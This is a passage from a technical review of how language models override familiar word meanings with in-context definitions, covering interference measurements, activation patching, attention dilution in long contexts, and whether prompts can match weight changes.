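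Interference also varied with the prompt's wording, averaging 3.15 nats when the prompt introduced the new meaning as the rule of a game, 2.06 as a glossary entry and 1.75 as a term in a technical document.

### Stronger priors, more interference

Wang also compared the interference with the strength of each prior, which is how strongly the model prefers the familiar answer when the prompt contains no definition. The last column of the table shows how much the interference rose for each extra nat of that preference.

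| Kind of redefinition | Example | Familiar answer | Average interference (nats) | Odds cut by a factor of | Rise per nat of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated meaning | "apple" means "river" | fruit | 3.97 | 53 | 0.20 |
| Another established meaning | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 13 | 0.19 |
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 3 | 0.03 |

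The link with prior strength is clear in the first three rows, but for antonyms it is too small to distinguish from zero. Wang's antonym prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the other prompts asked for "a word related to" it, so the difference could come from the question instead of the type of redefinition. It could also be that "small" already makes "big" more likely, so the old associations don't favor only one meaning.

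The slope would be 1 if a definition simply added a fixed amount to the margin, since each extra nat of prior would then reduce the margin by a full nat, and 0 if the definition completely suppressed the old association. The measured slopes are much closer to 0. For unrelated meanings, a prior ten times as strong cuts the odds of the new answer by a factor of only about 1.6. Errors in measuring the prior would make the slope look smaller than it is, so the true slope may be somewhat higher. Still, the definition seems to block most of the prior's effect.

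Wang found less interference in larger and instruction-tuned models after controlling for other differences. But the range of model sizes was too narrow to show whether interference would disappear in a much larger model.

### Restoring the lost margin

To find out where in the model the margin is lost, Wang used activation patching, which means copying chosen internal vectors from one run of the model into another. Here the vectors came from the neutral prompt and went into the conflict prompt. Recovery is the share of the lost margin that comes back:

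$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

If the margin is 2 with the familiar word and 5 with the neutral one, a patch that raises it from 2 to 4 recovers two-thirds of the loss.

Wang patched three positions: the defined word and its new meaning in the definition, and the defined word again in the question. Patching all three recovered 0.92 to 1.06 of the loss in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The best pair, the two occurrences of the defined word, recovered 0.59 to 0.89 at the same layer.

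Part of this result is unsurprising, because the two prompts differ only in the defined word, which appears at two of the three positions. In three of the models, the patch was also near the start of the network, where copying the vectors at those two positions is close to replacing the word itself. The third position is more interesting because it holds the same word in both prompts, such as "big". When Wang took the vector at that position from a different redefinition, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average margin ended up below where it started. However, the swapped vector usually came from a different word, so the swap may have removed information about what the new meaning was, rather than its connection to the defined word.

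The swap also shows that weakening the old answer isn't enough to remove interference. It lowered the old answer's score by 5.3 to 13.7 nats, at least as much as the successful patch did in each model, but it also lowered the new answer's score by 7.7 to 16.9 nats. Researchers therefore have to check both scores.

None of this explains why stronger priors cause more interference, for example why "apple" is harder to redefine when its tie to "fruit" is stronger. Wang patched only antonyms, the one kind of redefinition where prior strength made no detectable difference, and only cases that had already shown interference. The experiment shows which internal vectors can restore the margin in those cases.

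### Corrections and reminders

Old information can persist even when it was never in the weights. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters 200 short texts in which a second statement corrects the first. One text puts a meeting on Thursday, then corrects the day to Monday, and the model has to complete a sentence confirming the day. In the control, the first statement puts a dinner on Thursday instead, so both days still appear but only Monday ever applied to the meeting.

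In eight of the nine models, the corrected statement raised the log-odds of Thursday against Monday by 0.6 to 2.3 nats relative to the control, making the odds about 2 to 10 times as high. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered them. Ding concludes that the eight models still "prefer" the old value, but an increase relative to the control doesn't show this, because a model can still answer Monday nearly every time after a 2-nat increase toward Thursday.

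The design of transformers helps explain the effect. A model computes the vectors for "Thursday" when it reads that word, and a later correction can't change them, only the vectors that come after the correction. Ding blocked attention between chosen positions to see how the old value reached the answer. In three models, including the largest, the answer drew directly on the original statement. In the other six, blocking attention from the answer to the statement left the pull intact, but blocking it from all later positions removed the pull. In those models, the old value had reached the answer through the text in between, including the correction.

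Ding found a similar effect in grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes "the deer" to be what the man hunted, then has to give up that reading. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat a noun in the next sentence as an object. The effect was about three-quarters as large as after a sentence in which the corresponding noun really was an object. In the two largest models tested, replacing the vectors for "the deer" removed almost all of this effect.

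In these experiments, both values or readings come from the prompt, so neither is a learned association. The results suggest that interference is partly a general effect of keeping everything the model has read available to later tokens. Deleting a wrong statement from a prompt should therefore work better than adding a correction after it.

Using a word in its ordinary sense can also bring a learned association back. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested 870 ordered word pairs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A typical prompt redefines "letter" as "mouse" and asks the model to finish a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over all pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.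 But when one sentence using "mouse" in its normal sense came between the redefinition and the question, "mouse" again became more likely than "letter".

The old association must therefore have remained available, but the test doesn't show that it was active before the reminder. The reminder may have worked partly by making the word "mouse" itself more likely. The model could also reasonably have treated the reminder as evidence that the redefinition no longer applied.

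### When a definition fails to change the answer

If interference is strong enough, the model gives the wrong answer, as early large models often did. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task with prompts such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π. The smallest model in every series did better than chance, but in more than half of the series, the largest model scored at or below chance. At the time, this suggested that familiar meanings would be harder to override in larger models.

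The best current models have reversed that trend. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave 1,244 items from this task to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. Without the redefinitions, both OpenAI models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they hadn't lost the old associations.

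Definitions helped less in real contracts, which often give ordinary words such as "Products" a narrow meaning. GPT-5.6-terra got 320 of 1,500 questions wrong without the relevant definition. Supplying it fixed 163 of those errors, left 157 and introduced 83 new ones. Interference may account for some of the remaining errors, but Wu and Xiao also found that some definitions depended on other parts of the contract and some questions had faulty answer keys.

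Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, report failures in logic problems. One problem redefines $AB$, which normally means "A and B", as $A + B$, meaning "A or B", and asks for a simpler form of $AB + A'B$, where $A'$ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true:

$$(A + B) + (A' + B) = A + A' + B = 1$$

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered $B$, which is right only under the ordinary definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this definition but rejected another, which gave a standard logic gate nonstandard behavior.

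On redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each answered six of seven items correctly (86%) and Gemini answered five (71%), so one item changes a score by 14 points. The paper's breakdown of error types also doesn't match its list of failures. The study shows that these models made such errors but provides little evidence of how often.

Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) ran a larger test in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, using translation from Mandarin into English. They gave 150 familiar nouns new meanings, such as making the word for "programmer" mean "apple". Nine models used the new meaning in 75% of their translations. The rate was 71% for the most common nouns and 79% for the rarest, which fits Wang's finding that stronger associations interfere more.

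The overall rate includes prompts that told the models to ignore the new meaning, and seven of the nine models still used it most of the time on those prompts. GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in 29% of these cases without reasoning and in none with reasoning. With reasoning, it also used the new meaning in more than 99% of the other cases, so at least for this model, the instructions almost entirely determined which meaning it used.

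The simplest remedy may be to replace the familiar word with a new term, so that the old association isn't triggered. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, studied small classifiers that choose among options, each with a short label and a written definition. In most of them, the label largely determined the answer. Renaming the options "A" and "B" raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on a test where only the definitions stated the rule. The bias disappeared when the researchers changed the code to keep the labels out of the model's input.

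### What could separate the three views

The best models' answers and the small slopes in Wang's data give the override view some support. So does *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which used fabricated medical evidence describing a toaster as a treatment. After about six mentions, a classifier applied to the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct consistently placed "toaster" among medical interventions. The researchers describe the original knowledge as overwritten, but the classifier tested only one distinction, and Wang measured average interference of 1.72 nats in the same model.

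The selection view can claim that the old association stays available and returns after a reminder. It can also explain interference as doubt about which meaning applies. Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to the possibility that "doctor" has its usual meaning despite the glossary. If "hospital" has a probability of 10% under the usual meaning and "forest" 30% under the glossary, and "hospital" has almost none under the glossary, the odds are

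$$\frac{0.3}{0.001 \times 0.1} = 3{,}000$$

This is close to the actual odds in the doctor example. But an incomplete override would produce the same number, so interference alone doesn't distinguish the two views. The variation with wording, prior strength and type of redefinition fits the third view most directly, although it is also compatible with the other two.

There is little evidence on frontier models because most tests of them record only answers. If GPT-6-astra had the same odds on every item as in the doctor example, it would most likely make no errors on 1,244 questions, so its near-perfect score doesn't rule out substantial interference. Wang's largest model had 9 billion parameters, and Ding left out closed models because the analysis required exact probabilities and access to internal vectors.

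A developer with that access could repeat Wang's comparison on a frontier model, using priors from very weak to very strong and stating each definition once, twice, four times and eight times. The developer should spread the copies through the prompt, because Wu and colleagues found that repeating a definition in one place didn't reliably help, while putting one copy before the task and another after the text raised use of the new meaning to 87%. If interference fell to zero at every prior strength, the old association would have stopped affecting the answer. If interference leveled off above zero and still rose with prior strength, the old association would still be competing with the definition. The developer could then patch the unrelated meanings, swapping in vectors from prompts that share the same new meaning, to look for where prior strength enters the computation.

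Outside researchers could run a rougher version using only the model's answers. They would need to make the task hard enough that the model sometimes fails, for example by wording the definition tentatively or putting a long text before the question, and then compare its error rates for familiar and neutral words.

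## How much attention can carry

A long text between the glossary and the question can make the task harder because a head's attention always sums to one, and the definition of "doctor" has to share it with every other token the model has read. If a head spread its attention evenly, each token would get 0.1% of it in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.001% in one of 100,000. To pick out the definition, the head has to score it well above everything else, by a margin that grows with the length of the prompt.

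### Score dilution

Let $s^*$ be the score of the relevant token and $a^*$ its attention weight. Suppose that $m$ other tokens have scores no more than $D$ below $s^*$. Each of them adds at least $e^{s^*-D}$ to the total that softmax divides by, so

$$a^* \le \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+m\,e^{s^*-D}} = \frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-D}}$$

Many competing tokens can together draw most of the attention away from the relevant one, an effect Bansal and colleagues call score dilution. A single competitor that scores 5 below the relevant token gets only 0.7% as much attention, which is harmless. But 10,000 competitors at least that close together get at least about 67 times as much attention as the relevant token, leaving it with at most about 1.5% of the total.

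A similar calculation gives the gap that would be large enough. If all the other $T-1$ tokens score at least $D$ below the relevant one, its weight is at least $1/(1+(T-1)e^{-D})$. To guarantee it a share $p$ of the attention, the gap must satisfy

$$D \ge \ln\left((T-1)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

| Tokens in the prompt | Gap that guarantees 50% | Gap that guarantees 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
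| 100,001 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,001 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

This is the logarithmic margin requirement, where the margin is a gap between attention scores, not between the log-probabilities of two answers. Each tenfold increase in prompt length raises the required gap by only 2.3. But the matrices that produce the scores stay the same, so a gap that was wide enough in a short prompt doesn't automatically widen in a long one.

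The guarantee covers the worst case, in which every other token is as close a competitor as the gap allows. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, show that the logarithm also appears when the competing scores are random. To keep a share $p$ against $N$ competitors with independent scores $X$, the relevant token needs a score of about

$$s^* = \ln N + \ln \mathbb{E}[e^X] + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

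The middle term depends heavily on the few competitors with high scores. If there are 100,000 competitors and their scores follow a bell curve, getting half the attention requires a score 12 above their average when the standard deviation is 1, and 13.5 above it when the standard deviation is 2.

### Two tasks that get longer

Bansal and colleagues looked for dilution in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, they inserted a one-line bug into a large code repository and had the model find it among 5 to 10,000 lines. In the other, they had the model read a log of 25 to 500 bank transfers and find the one error, such as a balance that drops below zero. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, first when it wrote thousands of reasoning tokens before answering, and then with a method called query-only test-time training.

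| Task | Context tokens | Accuracy with reasoning | Attention on the target | Accuracy with query training | Attention on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 36% | 0.46 | 28% | 0.42 |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 6% | 0.22 | 14% | 0.41 |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 1% | 0.04 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Code | 512 | 50% | 0.64 | 46% | 0.58 |
| Code | 2,050 | 22% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.51 |
| Code | 10,000 | 10% | 0.12 | 20% | 0.35 |

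Reasoning helped with short contexts but added almost nothing with long ones. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a reasoning token gets information from the context through the same attention matrices. If it puts 1.5% of its attention on the bug, the bug supplies only 1.5% of the mixture that the head passes on, and later tokens can't recover from the reasoning token any information it didn't take in.

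The argument has an acknowledged exception, which is that reasoning does help once some token has attended to the evidence. Each new token also brings a new query, so if the model writes out what it needs to find, the new queries may match the right line much better than the original question did. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) proposes a similar remedy, having the model recite the relevant evidence before it solves the problem, which places a copy of the evidence close to the answer.

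Query-only training changes the queries directly. The model reads the context once and stores all its keys and values. It then takes a random stretch of 128 tokens from the context, measures how well it predicts each next token there, and adjusts only the query matrices $W_Q$ by gradient descent. After 32 such steps it answers the question. This costs about as much computation as 8,192 reasoning tokens. To see why it could help, suppose the training directly penalized low attention on the relevant token, with the loss $-\ln a^*$. The gradient with respect to the query would be

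$$\nabla_q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_j a_j k_j - k^*\Big)$$

where $k^*$ is the relevant token's key. A step against this gradient moves the query toward that key and away from the average of the keys it currently attends to. The real procedure doesn't know which token is relevant, since it trains on random stretches of text, so the formula doesn't prove that it will work. The measured attention does rise, though, and accuracy on the longest code contexts doubles. On questions about code repositories in the benchmark LongBench-v2, Qwen3-8B scored 30% with no reasoning, 44% with reasoning and 52% with query training. Gains on summarization were small.

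Dilution can't explain all the results in the table. With query training, attention on the error in the bank log was nearly the same at 512 and 2,536 tokens, but accuracy fell by half. A longer log also contains more sums to check, so the task gets harder.

Query training updates the model's weights, even if the user discards the update after one document. It improves the model's access to the context without changing the feed-forward blocks, the part that earlier experiments linked most closely to stored facts.

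### When the old answer returns

Dilution should matter most when the context contradicts something the model has learned. The definition may be 50,000 tokens back, but the word "doctor" is right there in the question and can still trigger "hospital". As a rough model, suppose that a definition with all the attention would add $C$ to the margin between the two answers, and that the learned association subtracts $P$:

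$$\text{margin} = a^*C - P$$

The model reverts to the old answer once $a^*$ falls below $P/C$. With $C = 20$ and competitors that all score 9 below the definition, it would revert to an association with $P = 4$ at about 32,000 competitors, and to one with $P = 10$ at about 8,000. Stronger associations should therefore reappear in shorter contexts.

There is evidence that learned answers return as contexts grow. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each on 300 questions that the model had always answered the same way. They gave the model a passage that supported or contradicted its answer and surrounded the passage with more and more irrelevant text. When the passage contradicted the learned answer, the models gave that answer more often as the context grew, especially Llama. Llama did better with supporting passages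 than with contradicting ones, and the difference grew to as much as 10 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues didn't measure attention, and part of the problem may be how models handle distance between tokens. They also tried STRING, which replaces large distances with smaller ones that are more common in training. It improved answers that depended on the context. But when the context was irrelevant, the models more often took a wrong answer from it instead of using what they had learned.

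Over short distances, adding text has no consistent effect across models. When Fouilhé and colleagues added 128 tokens of prose about plant cells, Pythia-2.8B became far more likely to follow a false statement about a capital, but the share of such answers fell by 39 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. 128 tokens are too few to dilute attention much, and other features of the prompt had larger effects. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital in the usual question format, but gave it 95% of the time when the final sentence began with "Of course".

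### Length and close competitors

The dilution bound depends on $m$, the number of close competitors, and not directly on the length of the prompt. Liu (2026) separates the two in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete a sentence with the code. The rest of the context was either neutral filler, such as random words, or statements in the same form about nouns from a list of 51.

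With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 100% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens, but with competing statements it did so only 11% to 21% of the time between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The drop came mainly from statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters scored 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with at least one. The attention that selected heads put on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of the context length.

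These numbers overstate the limits of attention, because nothing in the prompt marks one code as the right one. A perfect reader who found $n$ rival codes would still have to split the probability evenly among $n+1$ candidates and lose $\ln(n+1)$ nats. At 32,000 tokens, the contexts had about 50 rivals on average, which comes to 3.9 nats, compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B's median loss of 4.8. Much of the failure may therefore come from the question having no single answer. The result for neutral filler doesn't have this problem, and it matters more for overriding. It shows that tens of thousands of unrelated tokens need not weaken a stated fact, at least when the question repeats the fact's wording and nothing the model learned contradicts it.

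In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) mixed easy filler with hard distractors, which were passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer or make the question ambiguous. The contexts ran up to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%, and much less after that. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total drop occurred in that range.

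They also measured the score gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, in the 1% to 2% of heads that do most of the retrieval. The right passage scored 7 to 10 above easy filler but only 2 to 3 above hard distractors. Suppose it has 1,000 competitors of its own length, with a gap of 8.5 over easy ones and 2.5 over hard ones. The right passage gets about 83% of the attention if all the competitors are easy, 11% if 100 are hard, and 1% if all are hard. A gap of 9.1 would guarantee it 90%, so this model roughly meets that requirement for easy filler but falls far short for hard distractors.

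Another of their experiments suggests that length matters too. They shortened one set of contexts by removing hard distractors and another by removing random Wikipedia passages. As the contexts shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both sets, although the second kept all its hard distractors. If only hard distractors mattered, removing random passages should have had little effect. Real passages may be less neutral as filler than random words or a repeated sentence.

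*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* makes the strongest case that length itself hurts performance. Scores on math, question-answering and coding tasks fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. The loss persisted when the researchers hid the extra tokens from attention. Liu reproduced this on multiple-choice exam questions, but found that hiding filler can itself lower accuracy. In the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped 46 points with hidden filler but didn't drop when the same filler was visible. Hiding tokens leaves a long jump in the position numbers, which models don't encounter in training. Liu tested visible neutral filler on the exam questions only up to 4,096 tokens, where accuracy slipped from 59.1% to 57.5%, so length may still hurt reasoning.

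### What a short prompt can cancel

A different kind of bound treats the prompt as a control signal. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, put a prompt of $k$ tokens in front of a fixed text and ask which outputs of a self-attention layer such a prompt can produce. Take the layer's output at position $i$ of the fixed text when there is no prompt, and split it into a part along the desired output and a part at right angles to it, $Y_{\perp,i}$. The prompt has to cancel the second part. The self-attention control theorem states that no prompt of $k$ tokens can do so if

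$$\lVert Y_{\perp,i}\rVert > k\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\sigma_k M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

$M_u$ and $M_x$ are the lengths of the longest vectors in the prompt and in the fixed text. Each $\sigma$ is the most that the query, key or value matrix can stretch a vector. $g_i$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores that position $i$ gives to the fixed text, and $e^\alpha$ is the most that one prompt token can add to that sum. The theorem describes the same budget in terms of how much attention the prompt can take from the fixed text. The prompt has more influence when it is longer and less when the fixed text is longer.

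The theorem can show that an output is unreachable, but not that it is reachable. If $M_u$ and $M_x$ are equal, the inequality can hold only when the prompt is shorter than the fixed text, so a prompt at least as long as the fixed text avoids the limit. The theorem also concerns the exact direction of one layer's output, whereas an override only requires the new answer to become more probable than the old one.

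Bhargava and colleagues also searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction after a short Wikipedia excerpt. In Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, they succeeded more than 97% of the time for the excerpt's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely. For tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the rate in Falcon-7B was 46.43%. When the search succeeded, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. The true rates may be higher, because the search can miss prompts that work. These results show that a few tokens can often overcome a very low prior. But the search could pick any tokens, so the results are not evidence that a readable definition would do the same.

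### From one head to a whole model

The dilution bound applies to one head at one position, while a large model has hundreds of heads across dozens of layers. More heads give the definition more chances to influence the output, but the logarithmic limit still applies to each one. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), for a head to retrieve reliably, the size of its key vectors must grow at least in proportion to the square of the logarithm of the context length. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million doubles the logarithm and so quadruples the required size.

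More layers let information travel in steps. In six of the nine models that Ding tested, for example, the old value reached the answer through the text after it, including the correction. A definition could likewise pass into later uses of "doctor", and each of those could then serve as another source. Repeating the definition has a similar effect. With $r$ copies that score equally well, their combined attention in the worst case is

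$$\frac{r}{r+m\,e^{-D}}$$

so ten copies make up for ten times as many competitors. In the Pythia models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating a false capital twice instead of once raised the share of answers that followed it to between 85% and 97% at every size. There was no filler in those prompts, so repetition must do more than offset dilution.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether dilution in single heads adds up to a failure of the model. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a query, using sets of 256 documents, and then tested it on sets of 500 to 10,000. With 500 documents, the right one accounted for 91% of the attention output in layer 19, where the model selects its answer. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it accounted for 1%. The total output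 shrank by only about a third, so material from other documents had replaced the right document's contribution.

Some heads did better than the layer as a whole. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8% of queries, so having many heads delayed the failure in this model but didn't prevent it.

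The model's accuracy on web-search questions fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without any training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Dilution doesn't explain all of this decline, because a conventional retriever also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. The retriever compares the query with each document separately, so it has no attention to dilute across documents. Its accuracy fell because the larger collections contained more near misses. Dilution may explain why the small model did so much worse than the retriever, but Gemini scored only four percentage points below the retriever.

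### Attention that adapts to length

Developers can also change the attention mechanism. One option is to multiply every score by $c \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of competitors and $c$ is a constant. If each competitor scores $D$ below the relevant token, their combined weight relative to it becomes

$$N e^{-cD\ln N} = N^{1-cD}$$

which shrinks as the context grows, provided that $cD$ is greater than one. When Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model with this change, its accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. Another option is sparse attention, which removes competitors altogether. They had the model score all the documents partway through its layers and keep only the best 256 from then on, which lowers the required gap by about 3.7. Accuracy rose to 18.8% on the same questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it rose from 0.5% to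 78.5%, just below the conventional retriever.

Sharpening attention without retraining seems to reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues divided the attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9, which should favor the highest-scoring tokens, and accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. Even the model trained with both changes fell from 50% with 46 documents to 13.5% with 10,000 on a test with short biographies. But the size of the improvements suggests that much of the problem lies in how a particular model computes attention, and that a definition in a long context need not lose its influence in every design.

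### Measuring the limit on overriding

None of these experiments measured attention in a long context that contradicted a learned association. A developer could do so with the glossary prompts for "doctor" and for a neutral word such as "class", using contexts from a few hundred tokens to a million. The developer would vary the amount of neutral text and the number of similar definitions separately, and record both the margin and the attention on the definition.

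Liu's attention measurements predict failures but don't show what causes them. To find the cause, the developer could take a long prompt where "forest" has lost some of its margin and raise the attention on the definition to its level in the short prompt. The increase would apply at every later position, to include indirect routes. If the margin recovered fully, limited attention would have caused the loss. If it recovered for "class" but not for "doctor", length would also be strengthening the old association in some other way, beyond the interference already present in short prompts. Repeating this with weak and strong associations would test whether the stronger ones return in shorter contexts.

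## Whether a prompt can do all that a weight change can

Even if the model attends fully to the glossary, a prompt might still be a weaker tool than training. Theorists sometimes call the two equivalent, based on a theorem that proves only that every prompt has the same effect as some weight change. For prompts to do everything that training can, the converse would have to be true, so that every weight change had the same effect as some prompt.

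### A context as a weight change

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) argue that a suitable change to a transformer block's feed-forward weights could have the same effect as the context. They reason that the feed-forward block gets information about the context only through the vector it receives from attention.

Let $u$ be the vector that attention passes on when the prompt contains only the question, $u'$ the vector when the context is there too, and $W$ the first feed-forward matrix. The aim is to find a change $M$ that makes $u$ give the result that $u'$ gives with the original matrix:

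$$(W+M)\,u = W u'$$

$$M u = W(u'-u)$$

$$M = \frac{W(u'-u)\,u^\top}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The last line solves the second because $u^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$. $M$ is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. It adds a fixed vector in proportion to how far an input points along $u$, and so has no effect on inputs at right angles to $u$. Dherin and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

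For a small example, suppose that the matrix directly produces two scores, one for "hospital" and one for "forest", with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the glossary the scores are 2 and 0, so "hospital" wins. With it they are 2 and 3, so "forest" wins. The formula gives

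$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+M)\,u = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The changed matrix produces the glossary's scores without the glossary.

In a full transformer, the residual stream also carries the context's effect around the feed-forward block, so an exact match requires both the weight change and adding the vector $u'-u$ to the block's output. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs with the context and with the changed weights differed by about $10^{-6}$.

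The formula resembles the direct edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris, which is also a rank-one change. Dherin and colleagues show that every rank-one change with the required effect has the form

$$\frac{W(u'-u)\,r^\top}{r^\top u}$$

for some vector $r$. Their own solution uses $r = u$. The Space Needle edit has the same form with a different $r$, and changes the block's second matrix instead of the first.

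### Why this isn't a permanent edit

The change $M$ depends on $u$, and $u$ depends on the question. A second question might have the vector $(1,1)$ with or without the glossary, perhaps because it has nothing to do with doctors. Its correct scores are still 2 and 3, but keeping the first question's $M$ would change them to 2 and 6. A permanent edit would therefore change an answer that the glossary does not affect.

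Another fixed matrix would handle both questions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

With two-dimensional vectors, two independent questions determine the whole matrix, so a third would fit only by coincidence. With vectors of several thousand numbers, one fixed change to a block could match the context's effect exactly on several thousand independent questions. It could match more than that only if the context's effect happened to be a linear function of the question's vector.

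Dherin and colleagues therefore also look for a single matrix that comes as close as possible to reproducing the prompt's effect over a sample of questions. They tested this on linear regression in a one-layer model. As the sample grew to 100 questions, the matrix did almost as well on new questions as on those in the sample. It is much harder to determine whether one matrix could replace a page of instructions in a large language model.

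They also describe the change as a kind of learning, in which each new context token adds a step of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on a suitable loss. Their experiments on linear functions give the comparison more support, because the implicit steps pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning on the same examples.

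The theorem holds for any weights, even random ones, so it can't show that a model uses its context well. It also doesn't work in reverse, so there may be no prompt that imitates a given weight change $M$. The prompt would have to satisfy $W(u'-u) = Mu$ on every relevant question, and attention can only produce mixtures of the value vectors that the text supplies.

### What a prefix can't change within a layer

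Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prompt can't do everything a weight change can. They study prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the text at every layer, whereas a soft prompt places them only at the input. Any ordinary or soft prompt corresponds to some prefix, so a prompt placed before the text can't do anything a prefix can't.

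Suppose that position $i$ gives content token $j$ the attention weight $a(i,j) = e^{s(i,j)}/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the total over the content. A prefix vector with score $s(i,0)$ adds one term to that total and leaves the other scores alone:

$$a_{\text{new}}(i,j) = \frac{e^{s(i,j)}}{Z_i + e^{s(i,0)}} = (1-\alpha_i)\,a(i,j), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(i,0)}}{Z_i + e^{s(i,0)}}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. If a position gave three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention and the prefix takes half, they now get 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The head's output becomes

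$$o_{\text{new},i} = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i v_0$$

where $v_0$ is the prefix's value vector. The prefix shrinks the old output and adds a bias in a fixed direction. A longer prefix can mix several directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly varied the mixture from one input to another. Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and with them the order in which a head ranks the words.

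In one experiment, a very small transformer, with one layer and one head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix of one vector achieved 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

A prefix worked well when the model already had the skill. Another small model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) but could not tell which one the user wanted, so it was right about a quarter of the time on each. A prefix for one task raised its accuracy there to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix combined two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but a prefix for a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, reached only 1%.

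In a four-layer model, a low-rank adapter learned that counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values got 0%. The prefix's small number of trainable values therefore can't explain its failure. Adapters also succeeded where prompts failed on the two-coin target in the Bayesian experiments.

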